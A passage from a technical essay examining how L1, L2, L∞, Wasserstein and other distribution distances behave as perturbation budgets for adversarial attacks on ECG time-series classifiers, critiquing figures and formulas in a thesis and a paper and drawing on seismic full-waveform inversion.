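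Wessell's own results use averages. For attacks that minimised L2 against one network on ECG200, the thesis lists an average L1 of 0.064, a Wasserstein distance of 0.039 and a dynamic time warping distance of 4.414. Dynamic time warping can compare the series without stretching them, so its total can't exceed the summed L1. The 0.064 must therefore be a per-sample average. In these units L1 is 1.6 times the Wasserstein distance, not 100 times. The L2 column is smaller than the L1 column in every row, but neither L2 nor L2/√n can be smaller than the per-sample average of L1. A mean squared difference would fit. The thesis therefore uses L1, and probably L2, on two different scales.

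Even the standard deviation is an unreliable unit for this data set. In every correctly standardised series of 96 samples, the squared values have the same sum, about 96. According to *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026), the archive's version of ECG200 was standardised so badly that this sum alone separates the two classes perfectly. Raising every value of a correctly standardised heartbeat by 0.25 increases the sum from 96 to 102, so a network that has learned to use the sum might react to the change even though a cardiologist would ignore it.

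### Four distances in a fixed order

In common units, the value-based distance W₁ and the three norms always come in the same order:

W₁ ≤ L1/n ≤ L2/√n ≤ L∞.

W₁ is never larger than L1/n, because L1/n is the average distance when each sample is matched with the one at the same time, and W₁ is the smallest average distance over all matchings. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* shows that if the lower of two values is matched with the higher of two targets, swapping the targets never increases the total distance. Repeated swaps lead to the sorted matching, which therefore gives W₁.

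W₁ is the area between the cumulative distribution functions of the original and perturbed series. At a level t, the gap between the functions is the difference between the number of samples that rise past t and the number that fall past it, divided by n. Adding the two numbers instead of subtracting them gives an area of L1/n. W₁ therefore equals L1/n exactly when no range of levels has samples crossing it in both directions. This is always true when a perturbation only raises samples or only lowers them.

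W₁ also has a lower limit, which follows from the Kantorovich-Rubinstein formula given in *Projected and Reflected Sliced Wasserstein Kernels for Persistence Diagrams* (Uribe Castañeda and Petrache, 2026). In this formula, W₁ is the largest difference between a function's averages over the two sets of values, among all functions whose slope stays between −1 and 1. One such function leaves every value unchanged, so its averages are the two means, and W₁ must be at least as large as the change in the mean. For a lift of 0.25, no transport plan can give a distance below 0.25.

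**L1/n ≤ L2/√n.** This holds because (L2/√n)² − (L1/n)² is the variance of the sizes |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|, which is never negative. The two measures are equal only when all the sizes are equal.

**L2/√n ≤ L∞.** The average of the n squared changes can't exceed the largest of them. The two sides are again equal only when every sample changes by the same amount, up or down.

The next table covers four changes to a straight ramp of 96 samples, which rises by 1/24 at each step and by almost 4 in total.

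| Change to the ramp | W₁ | L1/n | L2/√n | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise every sample by 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Raise one sample by 24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.45 | 24 |
| Raise and lower alternate samples by 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exchange two samples 72 steps apart | 0 | 0.063 | 0.43 | 3 |

A single spike 24 standard deviations high has the same Wasserstein distance and the same L1 as Wessell's gentle lift. Only L2 and L∞ differ between the two. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* has a milder example of this effect, which it calls book-shifting. Raising every sample of (1, 2, 3, 4) by 2 gives (3, 4, 5, 6), while raising only the first two by 4 gives (5, 6, 3, 4). W₁ and L1/n are both 2 for both changes, but L∞ is 2 for the first and 4 for the second.

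For the zigzag, most of the rises and falls cancel because a sample that rises by 0.25 takes another sample's former value, except near the two ends of the ramp, so W₁ drops to 0.018.

The lift is a strange example for the Wasserstein distance. The value-based distance can never exceed L1/n, and the lift reaches that limit, so no perturbation with an L1 of 24 has a larger value-based distance. If the value-based distance is smaller relative to L1 for changes that people overlook, a vertical shift can't demonstrate this.

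Because of this fixed order, the L∞ ball of a given radius lies inside the L2/√n ball, which lies inside the L1/n ball, which lies inside the value-based Wasserstein ball. An attacker with a perfect search would therefore succeed at least as often within the Wasserstein ball as within the L∞ ball, regardless of which distance is better. Wang and colleagues recognise that comparing attacks at equal radius is unfair, and they match their attacks in another way.

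### The printed formula cannot give 0.25

The thesis gives this formula for the Wasserstein distance between two series u and v:

W(u, v) = Σᵢ | (u₁ + … + uᵢ) − (v₁ + … + vᵢ) |.

This is the cumulative-sum formula, which adds up the absolute differences between the running totals of u and v. It gives the time-based distance when u and v list masses at successive moments and have equal totals. Wessell admits in a footnote that the distance is strictly undefined for two vectors with different sums, and justifies using it by its record in other areas of machine learning.

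When one heartbeat is 0.25 above another at every sample, their running totals differ by 0.25 after one sample, 0.5 after two, and 24 after all 96. The formula adds these differences, giving 0.25 × (1 + 2 + … + 96) = 0.25 × 4,656 = 1,164, which is more than 4,000 times the 0.25 in the caption. Dividing by the number of samples gives 12.1, and dividing by its square gives 0.13, so neither rescaling produces the caption's value.

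The mismatch remains even if the inference about a vertical shift is wrong. Let Sᵢ be the difference between the running totals after i samples. Each change is δᵢ = Sᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁, so |δᵢ| ≤ |Sᵢ| + |Sᵢ₋₁|. Summing this inequality over the series counts each |Sᵢ| at most twice, so L1 is at most twice the result of the formula. Any two curves with an L1 distance of 24.0 must therefore score at least 12 by the formula.

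A zigzag that alternates between +0.25 and −0.25 reaches this minimum because its running total keeps returning to zero. The lift scores 1,164 and the zigzag 12, although L1, L2 and L∞ are the same for both. With the formula as printed, the distance between Wessell's two similar curves would be 97 times the distance between a heartbeat and a jagged copy of it.

Wang and colleagues arrive at the same formula in two steps. They first write the distance in terms of quantile functions, the inverses of the cumulative distribution functions. For a set of voltages, the quantile function is the sorted list, so this expression gives 0.25 for the lift. They then replace it with the sum over running totals, which gives 1,164. The two expressions agree when u and v are masses that add up to 1, placed at successive moments, but not when u and v are the voltages themselves. (The printed sum also has the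 wrong subscript inside it. Read literally, it is an L1 distance in which the i-th difference counts i times, and it also gives 1,164 for the lift.) The accompanying text describes moving "feature mass from one time step to another", which fits the running totals and the time-based distance.

Their numbers fit the value-based distance better. They report perturbations with a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 and an L∞ norm of up to 0.2. No single change can exceed the sum over running totals, so a sum of 0.01 would rule out an L∞ norm of 0.2. Their timings also fit the value-based distance better. Their attack first clips the series to an L∞ ball and then moves it into a Wasserstein ball, and the extra time for the second step became negligible as the two radii approached each other. The value-based distance would explain this, because at equal radii every clipped series already lies inside the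 Wasserstein ball. With the sum over running totals, the lift of 0.25 would still have a distance of 1,164 after clipping to an L∞ ball of radius 0.25, far outside a Wasserstein ball of the same radius.

The standard software may explain this. When given two series without weights, SciPy's Wasserstein function returns the value-based distance, which is 0.25 for the lift. The voltages of a correctly standardised heartbeat can't be used as weights, because they sum to zero and the function requires a positive sum. However, neither the thesis nor the paper by Wang and colleagues names the code used to compute its Wasserstein distances.

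We can therefore be fairly confident that the 0.25 in Wessell's caption did not come from the formula in the thesis, and that a value-based calculation would produce it. It is harder to establish which distance the attacks minimised. In Wessell's results, the attacks on the network mentioned above that minimised a Wasserstein distance had an average reported distance of 0.006 and an average L1 of 0.197. The sum over running totals, averaged in the same way as L1, would be at least half of 0.197, so the reported distance again looks value-based. The search might still have used the running totals, since a zigzag has a low score on both distances.

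### When two distances disagree about order

Changing the units of a distance can't change which of two altered heartbeats, A or B, is closer to the original. If A is closer under L1, it is also closer under L1/96. Two distances differ in more than their units when they produce a ranking reversal, meaning that A is closer than B under one distance and farther away under the other.

This holds only for series of the same length, because L1 grows with length. A 96-sample heartbeat raised by 0.12 has a smaller L1 than a 140-sample heartbeat raised by 0.1, but a larger L1/n.

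The three norms rank spread-out and concentrated changes differently. For a 96-sample heartbeat, L∞ counts raising every sample by 0.25 as a smaller change than raising a single sample by 1, while L1/n and L2/√n count it as a larger one. The value-based Wasserstein distance equals L1/n here because both changes only raise samples. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (2025) argues that a change at one point of a plotted series can be very noticeable, and compares it to altering an entire line of an image. If that is right, L∞ gives the better order for these two changes, and L1, L2 and the Wasserstein distance give the wrong one.

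The value-based distance and L1 can rank two changes in opposite orders only if some samples rise past levels that others fall past. On the ramp, the value-based distance is 0.018 for a zigzag of 0.25 and 0.2 for a lift of 0.2. This makes the zigzag much closer to the original, but the lift is closer under all three norms. The sum over running totals also puts the zigzag closer, at 12 against 931 for the lift. In the study by Han and colleagues, specialists recognised altered heartbeats by their square waves. Zigzags resemble those waves, so this reversal probably counts against the Wasserstein distance too.

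Two norms can rank a pair of changes in opposite orders only if the changes differ by less than a certain factor. L∞ is at most n times L1/n, so with 96 samples, if one change's L1/n is more than 96 times another's, its L∞ must also be larger. The factor is √96, or about 9.8, when L2/√n is compared with either of the other two norms. The value-based distance has no such limit, because it can be zero for a change that is large under every norm.

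Wang and colleagues write that Wasserstein and Euclidean distances can be "even opposite in some cases". Their opening figure is meant to show that the Wasserstein distance is closer to human perception. Its upper half shows two similar-looking heartbeats that are close in Wasserstein distance but far apart in L1. The caption gives no values for either distance, so the contrast may come from the difference between summing and averaging, as in Wessell's figure.

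The lower half uses one distance throughout, so it doesn't have this problem. A blue and a purple curve are both at an L∞ distance of 2.88 from a red one, yet the purple curve looks much farther away. The two curves are tied under L∞ rather than ranked in reverse. Such a tie can arise if one curve differs from the red one by 2.88 at a single sample and the other differs by 2.88 at every sample.

L1 and L2 would break that tie as well as the Wasserstein distance does. For the curve that differs at one sample, L1/n is 0.03 and L2/√n is 0.29. For the other curve, both are 2.88. The value-based distances are 0.03 and 2.88, the same as L1/n. Wang and colleagues do not give the L1, L2 or Wasserstein distances for their own blue and purple curves. Their figure is good evidence that L∞ misses a difference between the curves, but it gives no reason to prefer the Wasserstein distance to L1 or L2.

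A later figure in the same paper shows two altered heartbeats, both at a Wasserstein distance of 0.99 from the original. Wang and colleagues judge one to be less perceptible, the one their attack had first clipped to an L∞ ball. By the reasoning of the opening figure, this pair would count against the Wasserstein distance and in favour of L∞. Any distance that reduces 96 differences to a single number will have ties between changes that look different, so a reversal is better evidence than a tie, provided that people have judged which curve looks closer.

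## When a small Wasserstein distance hides a large pointwise difference

The example series has 100 samples, all zero except for a pulse of height 1 at samples 21 to 24. Five simple changes to it show how the L1 and L2 norms differ from the two Wasserstein calculations, one using values and the other using running totals.

| Change | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Value-based W₁ | Cumulative-sum formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
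| Raise every sample by 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 505 |
| Add +0.1 and −0.1 in alternation | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Move the pulse 4 samples later | 8 | 2.83 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Move the pulse 40 samples later | 8 | 2.83 | 1 | 0 | 160 |
| Double the height of the pulse | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 314 |

As with the heartbeat in the previous section, only the running totals distinguish the lift from the zigzag. The two tie for farthest from the original under L1, but the zigzag is the closest of all five under the cumulative-sum formula.

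The value of 314 for the doubled pulse is not a true transport distance, because the doubled pulse has more mass than the original. The running totals differ by 1, 2, 3 and 4 across the pulse and then by 4 at each of the remaining 76 samples. This is the same as moving the four surplus units of mass to an imaginary sample 101, over distances of 80, 79, 78 and 77 steps. The result therefore depends on where the pulse is, and doubling a pulse at samples 97 to 100 would give only 10. It also depends on the direction of the sum, since starting from the right-hand end would give 90 for the same two curves. If both curves are first scaled to a total of 1, the distance is 0, for the same reason that dimmed digits stayed inside every Wasserstein ball.

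### Reordering the samples

Both moved pulses have a value-based distance of 0, since each series still consists of 96 zeros and four ones. All 3,921,225 ways to place four ones among 100 samples lie inside the same value-based ball of radius 0. One of them is the original series reversed in time, which moves the pulse to samples 77 to 80. The cumulative-sum formula gives a distance of 224 for the reversal, because four units of mass each move 56 steps.

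On a curve with no flat stretches, reordering the samples can change nearly every one while the Wasserstein distance stays at 0. Reversing the 96-sample ramp from the previous section gives an average difference L1/n of 2, half the height of the ramp. A smaller reordering can also matter. If two neighbouring samples on the side of a heartbeat's main spike differ by one standard deviation, swapping them cuts a notch into the spike, a change with an L∞ norm of 1.

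Ignoring position is useful in some applications. Thorpe and colleagues describe colour transfer, in which a program recolours one photograph with the palette of another. A common method compares the histograms of the two images by optimal transport, ignoring where each colour appears. But they used the graph-based distance to include position, because they wanted the recolouring to depend on it. Position matters at least as much in an ECG, because cardiologists read it by the order and timing of its waves.

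### Moving a pulse along the time axis

If the pulse moves k samples later, the cumulative-sum formula gives 4k for any k. L1 is 2k up to k = 4, then stays at 8 because the old and new pulses no longer overlap. L2 also stops growing at k = 4, and L∞ is already 1 after a single step. All three norms are therefore the same for a delay of 4 samples as for a delay of 40.

*Application of the Wasserstein metric to seismic signals* works out the same contrast for a triangular hat of height 1 and width 2. The squared L2 distance between the hat and a copy shifted by s is about 2s² for small s and constant once the two no longer overlap. (The paper gives the constant as 2, but it is 4/3, because each squared hat has an integral of 2/3.) For hats scaled to a mass of 1, the squared Wasserstein distance of order 2 is s² for every s.

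The time-based distance multiplies the mass moved by the number of steps it moves, so it can stay small when a tall feature shifts a short way. Moving a spike of height 5 by one sample gives a distance of 5, the same as the zigzag of 0.1. The largest pointwise difference is 5 for the spike and 0.1 for the zigzag.

### Oscillations that cancel

The running total of a zigzag keeps returning to zero. If the perturbation stays at +0.1 for longer before switching to −0.1, the running total grows larger before it returns. With blocks of 1, 5, 25 and 50 samples, the formula gives 5, 25, 125 and 250, while L1 stays at 10, L2 at 1 and L∞ at 0.1.

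The cleanest way to see the effect is with a smooth ripple. Let one density be flat, equal to 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the other be 1 + a·cos(2πkt), where a is between 0 and 1 and k is the number of whole waves. Both have a total mass of 1. The pointwise difference is a·cos(2πkt), and since the average of |cos| over whole waves is 2/π,

L1 = ∫ |a·cos(2πkt)| dt = 2a/π,

whatever k is. For the Wasserstein distance, integrate the difference first to get the gap between the two cumulative curves:

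F(t) = a·sin(2πkt) / (2πk).

The area under |F| is its peak height times 2/π, so

W₁ = a/(2πk) · 2/π = a/(π²k).

| Number of waves k | L1, for a = 0.5 | W₁, for a = 0.5 | L1 divided by W₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.0507 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 0.318 | 0.0025 | 126 |

The ripple with 20 waves is as high as the slow one and differs from the flat density by the same amount on average, but mass only has to travel from each crest to the neighbouring troughs, a twentieth as far as in the slow ripple. The L2 and L∞ distances do not depend on k either.

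W₁ also depends on where the wave starts. With a sine instead of a cosine, the running total never goes below zero, and W₁ is a/(2πk), about 1.6 times as large. Madras and Sezer (2010), in *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence*, use the sine version with a = 1 to show that a sequence of densities can approach the flat density in Wasserstein distance but not in L1.

The distance of order 2, W₂, behaves in much the same way. *On a linearization of quadratic Wasserstein distance* (2022) reports a theorem by Rémi Peyre for densities that stay between two positive constants, α and β. For these densities, W₂ lies between β^(−1/2) and α^(−1/2) times a negative Sobolev norm of their difference. On an interval, this norm is the L2 norm of the gap F between the cumulative curves. Integrating a wave divides its height by its frequency, so the norm weights each component of a perturbation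 in inverse proportion to its frequency. For the ripple with a = 0.5, the theorem gives a W₂ between 0.046/k and 0.080/k.

Thorpe and colleagues go further and say that transport is insensitive to fast noise regardless of its amplitude, although W₁ grows with a in the formula above. Their claim makes sense as an upper limit, because a curve scaled to a total of 1 has only one unit of mass to move, and with a fast ripple no part of it has to travel much more than a wavelength. They propose the graph-based distance as a remedy because it grows with a ripple's height, not its wavelength. This is true on the flat stretches of the pulse series, where matching a point to a different time cannot remove the difference between 0.1 and 0. On a slope, it depends on the penalty for moving in time. For the ramp, which rises by 1/24 per step, a penalty below 1/24 per step would let a zigzag partly cancel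 again.

Changes can also cancel in the value-based distance, by an amount that depends on the original curve. In the pulse table, the zigzag adds its full 0.1 to the distance because the original has no samples at 0.1 or −0.1 to match the new ones. On the ramp, most of the zigzag cancelled. A heartbeat has both flat stretches and slopes, so the same zigzag adds more to the distance on the flat stretches than on the slopes.

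### Bounds between W₁ and L1

A small L1 norm does guarantee a small time-based distance, provided that the two curves have equal mass and the record has a limited length. For two densities on an interval of length D,

W₁ ≤ (D/2) · L1.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Statistical OT Lecture 2* proves the bound using a transport plan that leaves in place the mass the two densities share, which at each point is the smaller of the two heights. The plan then moves the surplus in some places to fill an equal shortage in others. The amount moved is the total variation distance, which is half of L1 because L1 counts both the surplus and the shortage. No unit of mass travels farther than D, so the plan's total mass times distance is at most D times L1/2. The Wasserstein distance is the minimum of this total over all transport plans, so it cannot be larger.

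In the pulse series, mass can move at most 99 steps, so the Wasserstein distance between two series with equal totals is at most 49.5 times L1. The moved pulses have an L1 of 8, which gives a bound of 396, well above their Wasserstein distances of 16 and 160. Moving a single spike from the first sample to the last reaches the bound exactly. The lift and the doubled pulse can exceed it because they add mass, and they do, with 505 against 495 and 314 against 198. The bound also requires a limit on how far mass can move. In an example from Carnegie Mellon University, moving a tiny share ε of the mass infinitely far away leaves the total variation at ε but makes the Wasserstein distance infinite.

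There is no bound in the other direction, of the form L1 ≤ C · W₁ with one constant C for all pairs of densities. For the ripple, L1 is 2πk times W₁, so any proposed C fails when k is large enough. Shrinking the Wasserstein budget doesn't help, because for any positive budget, a ripple with a = 1 and a large enough k fits within it and still has an L1 of 0.64.

Sampling limits k, since a series can't oscillate faster than once every two samples. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, collect the known relations among ten distances between distributions, and several of these relations depend on the smallest gap between two points. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) generalises one of them. On a finite set of points, W₁ is at least the smallest gap times the total variation, because any mass that moves has to move at least that far. With a gap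 of one time step, this gives the limit from the previous section, that L1 is at most twice the cumulative-sum formula.

For a perturbation that adds no mass overall, the formula therefore lies between 0.5 and 49.5 times L1 when there are 100 samples, and the range is wider for longer series. If time runs from 0 to 1 over the whole record, the gap between samples is 1/n, and L1 can be up to 2n times W₁. So recording the same heartbeat more finely loosens the bound on L1, from 200 times W₁ with 100 samples to 2,000 times W₁ with 1,000.

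### A converse for smooth curves

A usable converse has to exclude fast ripples. Acciaio, Hou and Pammer (2025), in *Estimating causal distances with non-causal ones*, derive one as a step towards a theorem about random processes, extending a sharp result published by Minwoo Chae and Stephen Walker in 2020. Suppose that both densities have m derivatives, and let R be a measure of their roughness: the L1 norms of the densities and of their derivatives up to order m, added together. Then

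L1 ≤ C · R^(1/(m+1)) · W₁^(m/(m+1)),

with a constant C that does not depend on the two densities. Inequalities of this kind are called interpolation inequalities, because they bound one quantity by a mixture of a weaker and a stronger one. For m = 1 the right-hand side is C·√(R·W₁). If R stays below a fixed limit, a Wasserstein distance 100 times smaller makes the bound on L1 10 times smaller. With two derivatives, it becomes about 22 times smaller.

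The ripple's slope has an L1 norm of 4ak, so R is 2 + 4ak, ignoring the ends of the interval. As k increases and the ripple gets rougher, W₁ shrinks and R grows, and √(R·W₁) approaches 2a/π. This is the L1 distance, so the ripple no longer contradicts the inequality.

The proof blurs both densities and then chooses how much to blur. It carries over to a time series with a moving average. Let T be the value of the cumulative-sum formula for a perturbation δ, and let V be the sum of its jumps, |δ₁| + |δ₂ − δ₁| + … + |δₙ − δₙ₋₁|. The average of δ over the latest w samples is the change in the running total over those samples, divided by w. Adding up the absolute averages therefore gives at most 2T/w. Blurring also changes the perturbation, but by no more than (w − 1)V/2 in total. So, for every window length w,

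L1 ≤ (w − 1)V/2 + 2T/w.

With w = 1, this becomes L1 ≤ 2T, the bound that sampling alone provides, so a budget of T = 1 allows an L1 of up to 2. If the budget also limits V to 0.1, a window of six samples lowers the bound to 0.25 + 0.33 = 0.58.

The term 2T/w shows that a small time-based distance limits the pointwise change only in a blurred copy of the series. The zigzag has an L1 of 10, but a ten-sample moving average reduces it to at most 1. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) mentions a general version of this, in which W₁ bounds the total variation between two distributions after both are blurred with a sufficiently smooth distribution.

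Under stronger assumptions, the Wasserstein distance gives a tighter bound on L1. Ivkovic and Rásonyi (2025), in *Rate estimates for weighted total variation norm in terms of Wasserstein distances*, consider densities that have derivatives of every order, all decaying faster than any inverse power of the distance from the origin. A weighted L1 distance between two such densities is at most C · W_q^(1−ε), for any order q above 1 and any ε between 0 and 1. The exponent can be arbitrarily close to 1, but C depends on ε and on the bounds assumed for the derivatives. Ivkovic and Rásonyi say they do not know whether the result holds for q = 1, the order that the ECG papers use.

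All these results require a limit on the roughness of both the original and the altered curve. Natural signals often have such a limit because their source, such as a heart or an amplifier, can change only at a limited rate. An attacker's series has no such limit unless the perturbation budget includes one.

### Why seismologists want these properties

Several of the results above come from, or were applied in, the search for oil and gas. In full-waveform inversion, geophysicists set off a small explosion or vibration, record the echoes at the surface, and try to work out the speed of sound in the rock below. They simulate the echoes for a guessed set of speeds, measure the distance between the simulated and recorded signals, and adjust the speeds to reduce it. If the guessed speed is too low, the simulated wave arrives late, so much of the difference between the two signals is a shift in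 time.

L2 handles such shifts badly. For a long cosine wave of wavelength ℓ and a copy delayed by s, the average squared difference is 1 − cos(2πs/ℓ), which grows until the delay is half a wavelength and then shrinks. With a wavelength of 10 samples, a delay of 6 gives 1.81, a delay of 7 gives 1.31, and a delay of 10 gives 0, because the wave then coincides with its next cycle. A program that adjusts the speed in small steps to reduce L2 would therefore increase a delay of 6 instead of reducing it. Engquist and Yang describe this failure, which geophysicists call cycle skipping. A real seismic pulse dies away, so the false match is only partial, but the search still gets stuck in this local minimum. *Seismic Imaging and Optimal Transport* lists this as one of the three main computational difficulties of the method.

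The squared Wasserstein distance of order 2 has no such traps when the signals are positive. If a signal with a mass of 1 moves by s, every unit of mass moves by s, and W₂² is s² whatever the shape of the signal. Engquist, Froese and Yang (2016), in *Optimal Transport for Seismic Full Waveform Inversion*, prove a more general formula for two different signals f and g. In one dimension, moving f by s gives

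W₂²(fₛ, g) = W₂²(f, g) + s² + 2s · (centre of mass of f − centre of mass of g).

This is a parabola in s, lowest where the two centres of mass coincide. Engquist and colleagues also prove that W₂² is convex, so it has no local minimum other than the lowest, when one signal is a stretched copy of the other and when part of a signal loses amplitude.

Real seismic signals go below zero, so the advantage depends on how they are made positive. Yang, Engquist and colleagues (2016), in *Application of Optimal Transport and the Quadratic Wasserstein Metric to Full-Waveform Inversion*, found that splitting signals into positive and negative parts worked in small tests but less well on large problems. They instead added a constant, about 1.1 times the depth of the lowest trough, and rescaled. This version is no longer convex under simple shifts, which they call a "serious problem", but they report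 that it works remarkably well on realistic examples. The parabola therefore does not fully explain the success in practice.

### Noise that barely registers

Seismologists also value the way oscillations cancel, because instruments add noise. Engquist and colleagues consider a positive density g on the interval from 0 to 1. They divide the interval into N equal cells, add to each cell an independent random number between −c and c, where c is smaller than the lowest value of g, and rescale the result to a mass of 1. They prove that the expected squared W₂ distance between the noisy and clean densities shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the expected squared L2 distance does not shrink.

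This happens because the running total of independent noise is a random walk. After N steps of size about c, a random walk has typically moved by about c√N rather than cN, because most of the ups and downs cancel. Each cell is 1/N wide, so the gap between the cumulative curves is of the order of c/√N, and its square c²/N. For a flat density, squared W₂ is about c²/(18N) and squared L2 is about c²/3. With c = 0.5 and 100 cells, these are 0.00014 and 0.083. With 10,000 cells, squared W₂ falls to 0.0000014, while squared L2 is still 0.083. Yang and colleagues conclude that even very strong noise has a negligible effect on the mismatch when there are many data points.

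The tests by Engquist and colleagues are mostly encouraging. In one, the search recovered twelve wave speeds from a noisy signal to within 0.0091, starting from guesses that were each off by 0.25. A simpler test, with a single layer and noise of about 2% of the signal's peak, went less well. The search ended at a depth of 2.22 and a speed of 1.10, when the true values were 2 and 1. The wrong values gave a smaller squared distance from the noisy signal (0.00034) than the true ones (0.00075).

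Engquist and colleagues attribute the error to the noise. A likely explanation is that they set all negative values to zero after adding it. In quiet stretches, this left only the positive half of the noise, which doesn't cancel out. The theorem covers noise that averages to zero, and we can infer little from it about other kinds.

### From fitting signals to limiting an attack

In seismology, the difference between the two signals arises naturally from a delay, which the search should find, and noise, which it should ignore. A distance that shrinks the noise and keeps the delay suits this task. When the distance is used as a perturbation budget, however, an attacker chooses the difference and can make large changes of any kind to which the distance gives little weight.

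For the pulse series, a time-based budget of 505, calculated with the cumulative-sum formula, allows an attack to raise the whole series by 0.1. The same budget allows a zigzag of ±10.1, ten times the height of the pulse, and allows the pulse to move anywhere later in the record. Reducing the budget to 5 limits the zigzag to 0.1, but it also limits the lift to 0.001. No single budget makes both limits reasonable. With a value-based budget of 0.1, an attack may raise the series by 0.1 or rearrange all 100 samples in any order.

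The noise theorem also describes an average over random perturbations, while an attacker can choose the best one. Independent noise cancels only partly, but an attacker can alternate the signs so that neighbouring changes cancel. On a flat density with N cells, alternating between +c and −c gives a squared W₂ of c²/(3N²), which is smaller than the expected value for random noise of the same range by a factor of N/6. With 100 cells, this factor is about 17, even though the alternating perturbation has three times the squared L2. An attacker can therefore fit a larger perturbation into a small Wasserstein ball than the theorem suggests.

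Wasserstein distance's sensitivity to delays carries over better from seismology to limiting perturbations. The time-based distance grows with the length of a delay, so it at least distinguishes a pulse that moves by 4 samples from one that moves by 40, which L1, L2 and L∞ cannot do. Seismologists compare signals along the time axis, so their results do not support the value-based distance, which is zero for both moves. The published ECG figures appear to use the value-based distance.

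How much an attacker gains from fast oscillations depends on the classifier. Consider a linear one, which multiplies each sample by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. For a perturbation that adds no mass overall, rewriting the sum in terms of the running totals Sᵢ gives

Σ wᵢδᵢ = Σ Sᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁),

so the output can move by at most the cumulative-sum budget times the largest difference between neighbouring weights. With 100 weights that alternate between +0.5 and −0.5, a budget of 5 can move the output by 5, and the zigzag of 0.1 does so. With weights that follow one slow cosine wave of height 0.5 across the record, the same budget can move the output by only 0.16. An L∞ budget of 0.1 distinguishes much less between the two classifiers: it can move the first output by 5 and the second by about 3.2.

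For small changes, a neural network behaves approximately like a linear model whose weights are its gradient. The square waves that projected gradient descent adds to ECGs follow the sign of this gradient and switch sign many times within a heartbeat. This suggests that ECG networks respond quite strongly to the fast oscillations that a time-based Wasserstein budget hardly limits.

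## Other distances between distributions, and distances that align time

Both versions of the Wasserstein distance allow changes that are easy to see on a plot, because the value-based distance ignores when each value occurs and the time-based distance gives little weight to fast oscillations. Statisticians have many other distances between distributions, and people who compare time series often prefer to stretch one curve in time to line it up with the other.

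### Five other distances between sets of values

*On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015) traces the links between several of these distances in two-sample testing, which uses two batches of independent measurements to decide whether both came from the same distribution. The tests ignore the order of the measurements, since order carries no information when measurements are independent. The samples of a heartbeat are not independent, and their order matters.

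Let p(v) and q(v) be the shares of samples with the value v in the original and altered series, and let F and G be their cumulative distribution functions. X and X′ are values picked at random from the original series, Y and Y′ are values picked at random from the altered series, and E stands for an average.

- Total variation = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|, the share of samples whose values have no counterpart in the other series.
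- Kullback-Leibler divergence = Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)), which is infinite if the original contains a value that the altered series lacks.
- Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance = the largest gap |F(t) − G(t)|.
- Energy distance, also known as the Cramér distance = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|. For values on a line this equals 2∫(F − G)² dt.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) = √( E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y) ), where the kernel k scores how alike two values are. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/γ²), with a width γ that the user sets.

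Applied to the 100-sample pulse series, they give the following results.

| Change | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Energy | MMD, γ = 1 | Value-based W₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise every sample by 0.1 | 1 | infinite | 0.96 | 0.185 | 0.133 | 0.1 |
| Add +0.1 and −0.1 in alternation | 1 | infinite | 0.48 | 0.092 | 0.016 | 0.1 |
| Move the pulse 4 or 40 samples later | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
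| Double the height of the pulse | 0.04 | infinite | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.045 | 0.04 |

Raising the series by 0.1 turns its zeros into 0.1 and its ones into 1.1, so the original and raised series share no values. Total variation is therefore at its maximum of 1, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.96 because 96 of the 100 original samples lie below any level between 0 and 0.1, and none of the raised samples do. Raising the series by only 0.001 leaves all three unchanged, while W₁ falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The three measures compare shares of samples and don't use how far any value moved.

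This can rank a small change above a large one. On the 96-sample ramp, which rises by 1/24 per step, adding 0.25 shifts the values by exactly six steps, so 90 of the old values recur and total variation is 0.06. Adding only 0.02 leaves no value in common, so total variation is 1. Sorting the values into bins helps, but the result then depends on the bins. With bins 0.25 wide starting at 0, raising the pulse series by 0.1 gives a total variation of 0 because no sample leaves its bin.

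The energy distance depends on how far values move. The term E|X − Y| is the average distance moved when each sample is spread evenly over all the samples of the other series, and the remaining terms subtract the same average for each series with itself. Ramdas and colleagues show that a smoothed form of optimal transport, which favors plans that spread mass out, has the Wasserstein distance at one extreme and yields the energy distance at the other. They also recall the known result that every kernel has a matching distance between values, and that using this distance in the energy formula in place of the absolute difference gives the squared MMD.

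MMD barely grows once values move farther than about the width γ. With γ = 0.01, raising the pulse series by 0.1 or by 0.5 gives the same MMD, 1.36. With γ = 1, the zigzag is eight times closer to the original than the lift is, although the two are equally far from it under W₁. Setting a budget with MMD therefore requires choosing γ first, much as the graph-based transport distance requires choosing a weight for movement in time.

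All five distances are 0 for both moved pulses and for every other rearrangement of the samples, so replacing the value-based Wasserstein distance with any of them does not fix its main defect.

### Budgets on summary statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, limit a few summary statistics instead of a whole distribution. An altered series x′ is within the budget if each chosen feature S₁, …, Sₘ changes by no more than its own limit:

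|Sᵢ(x′) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ for every i.

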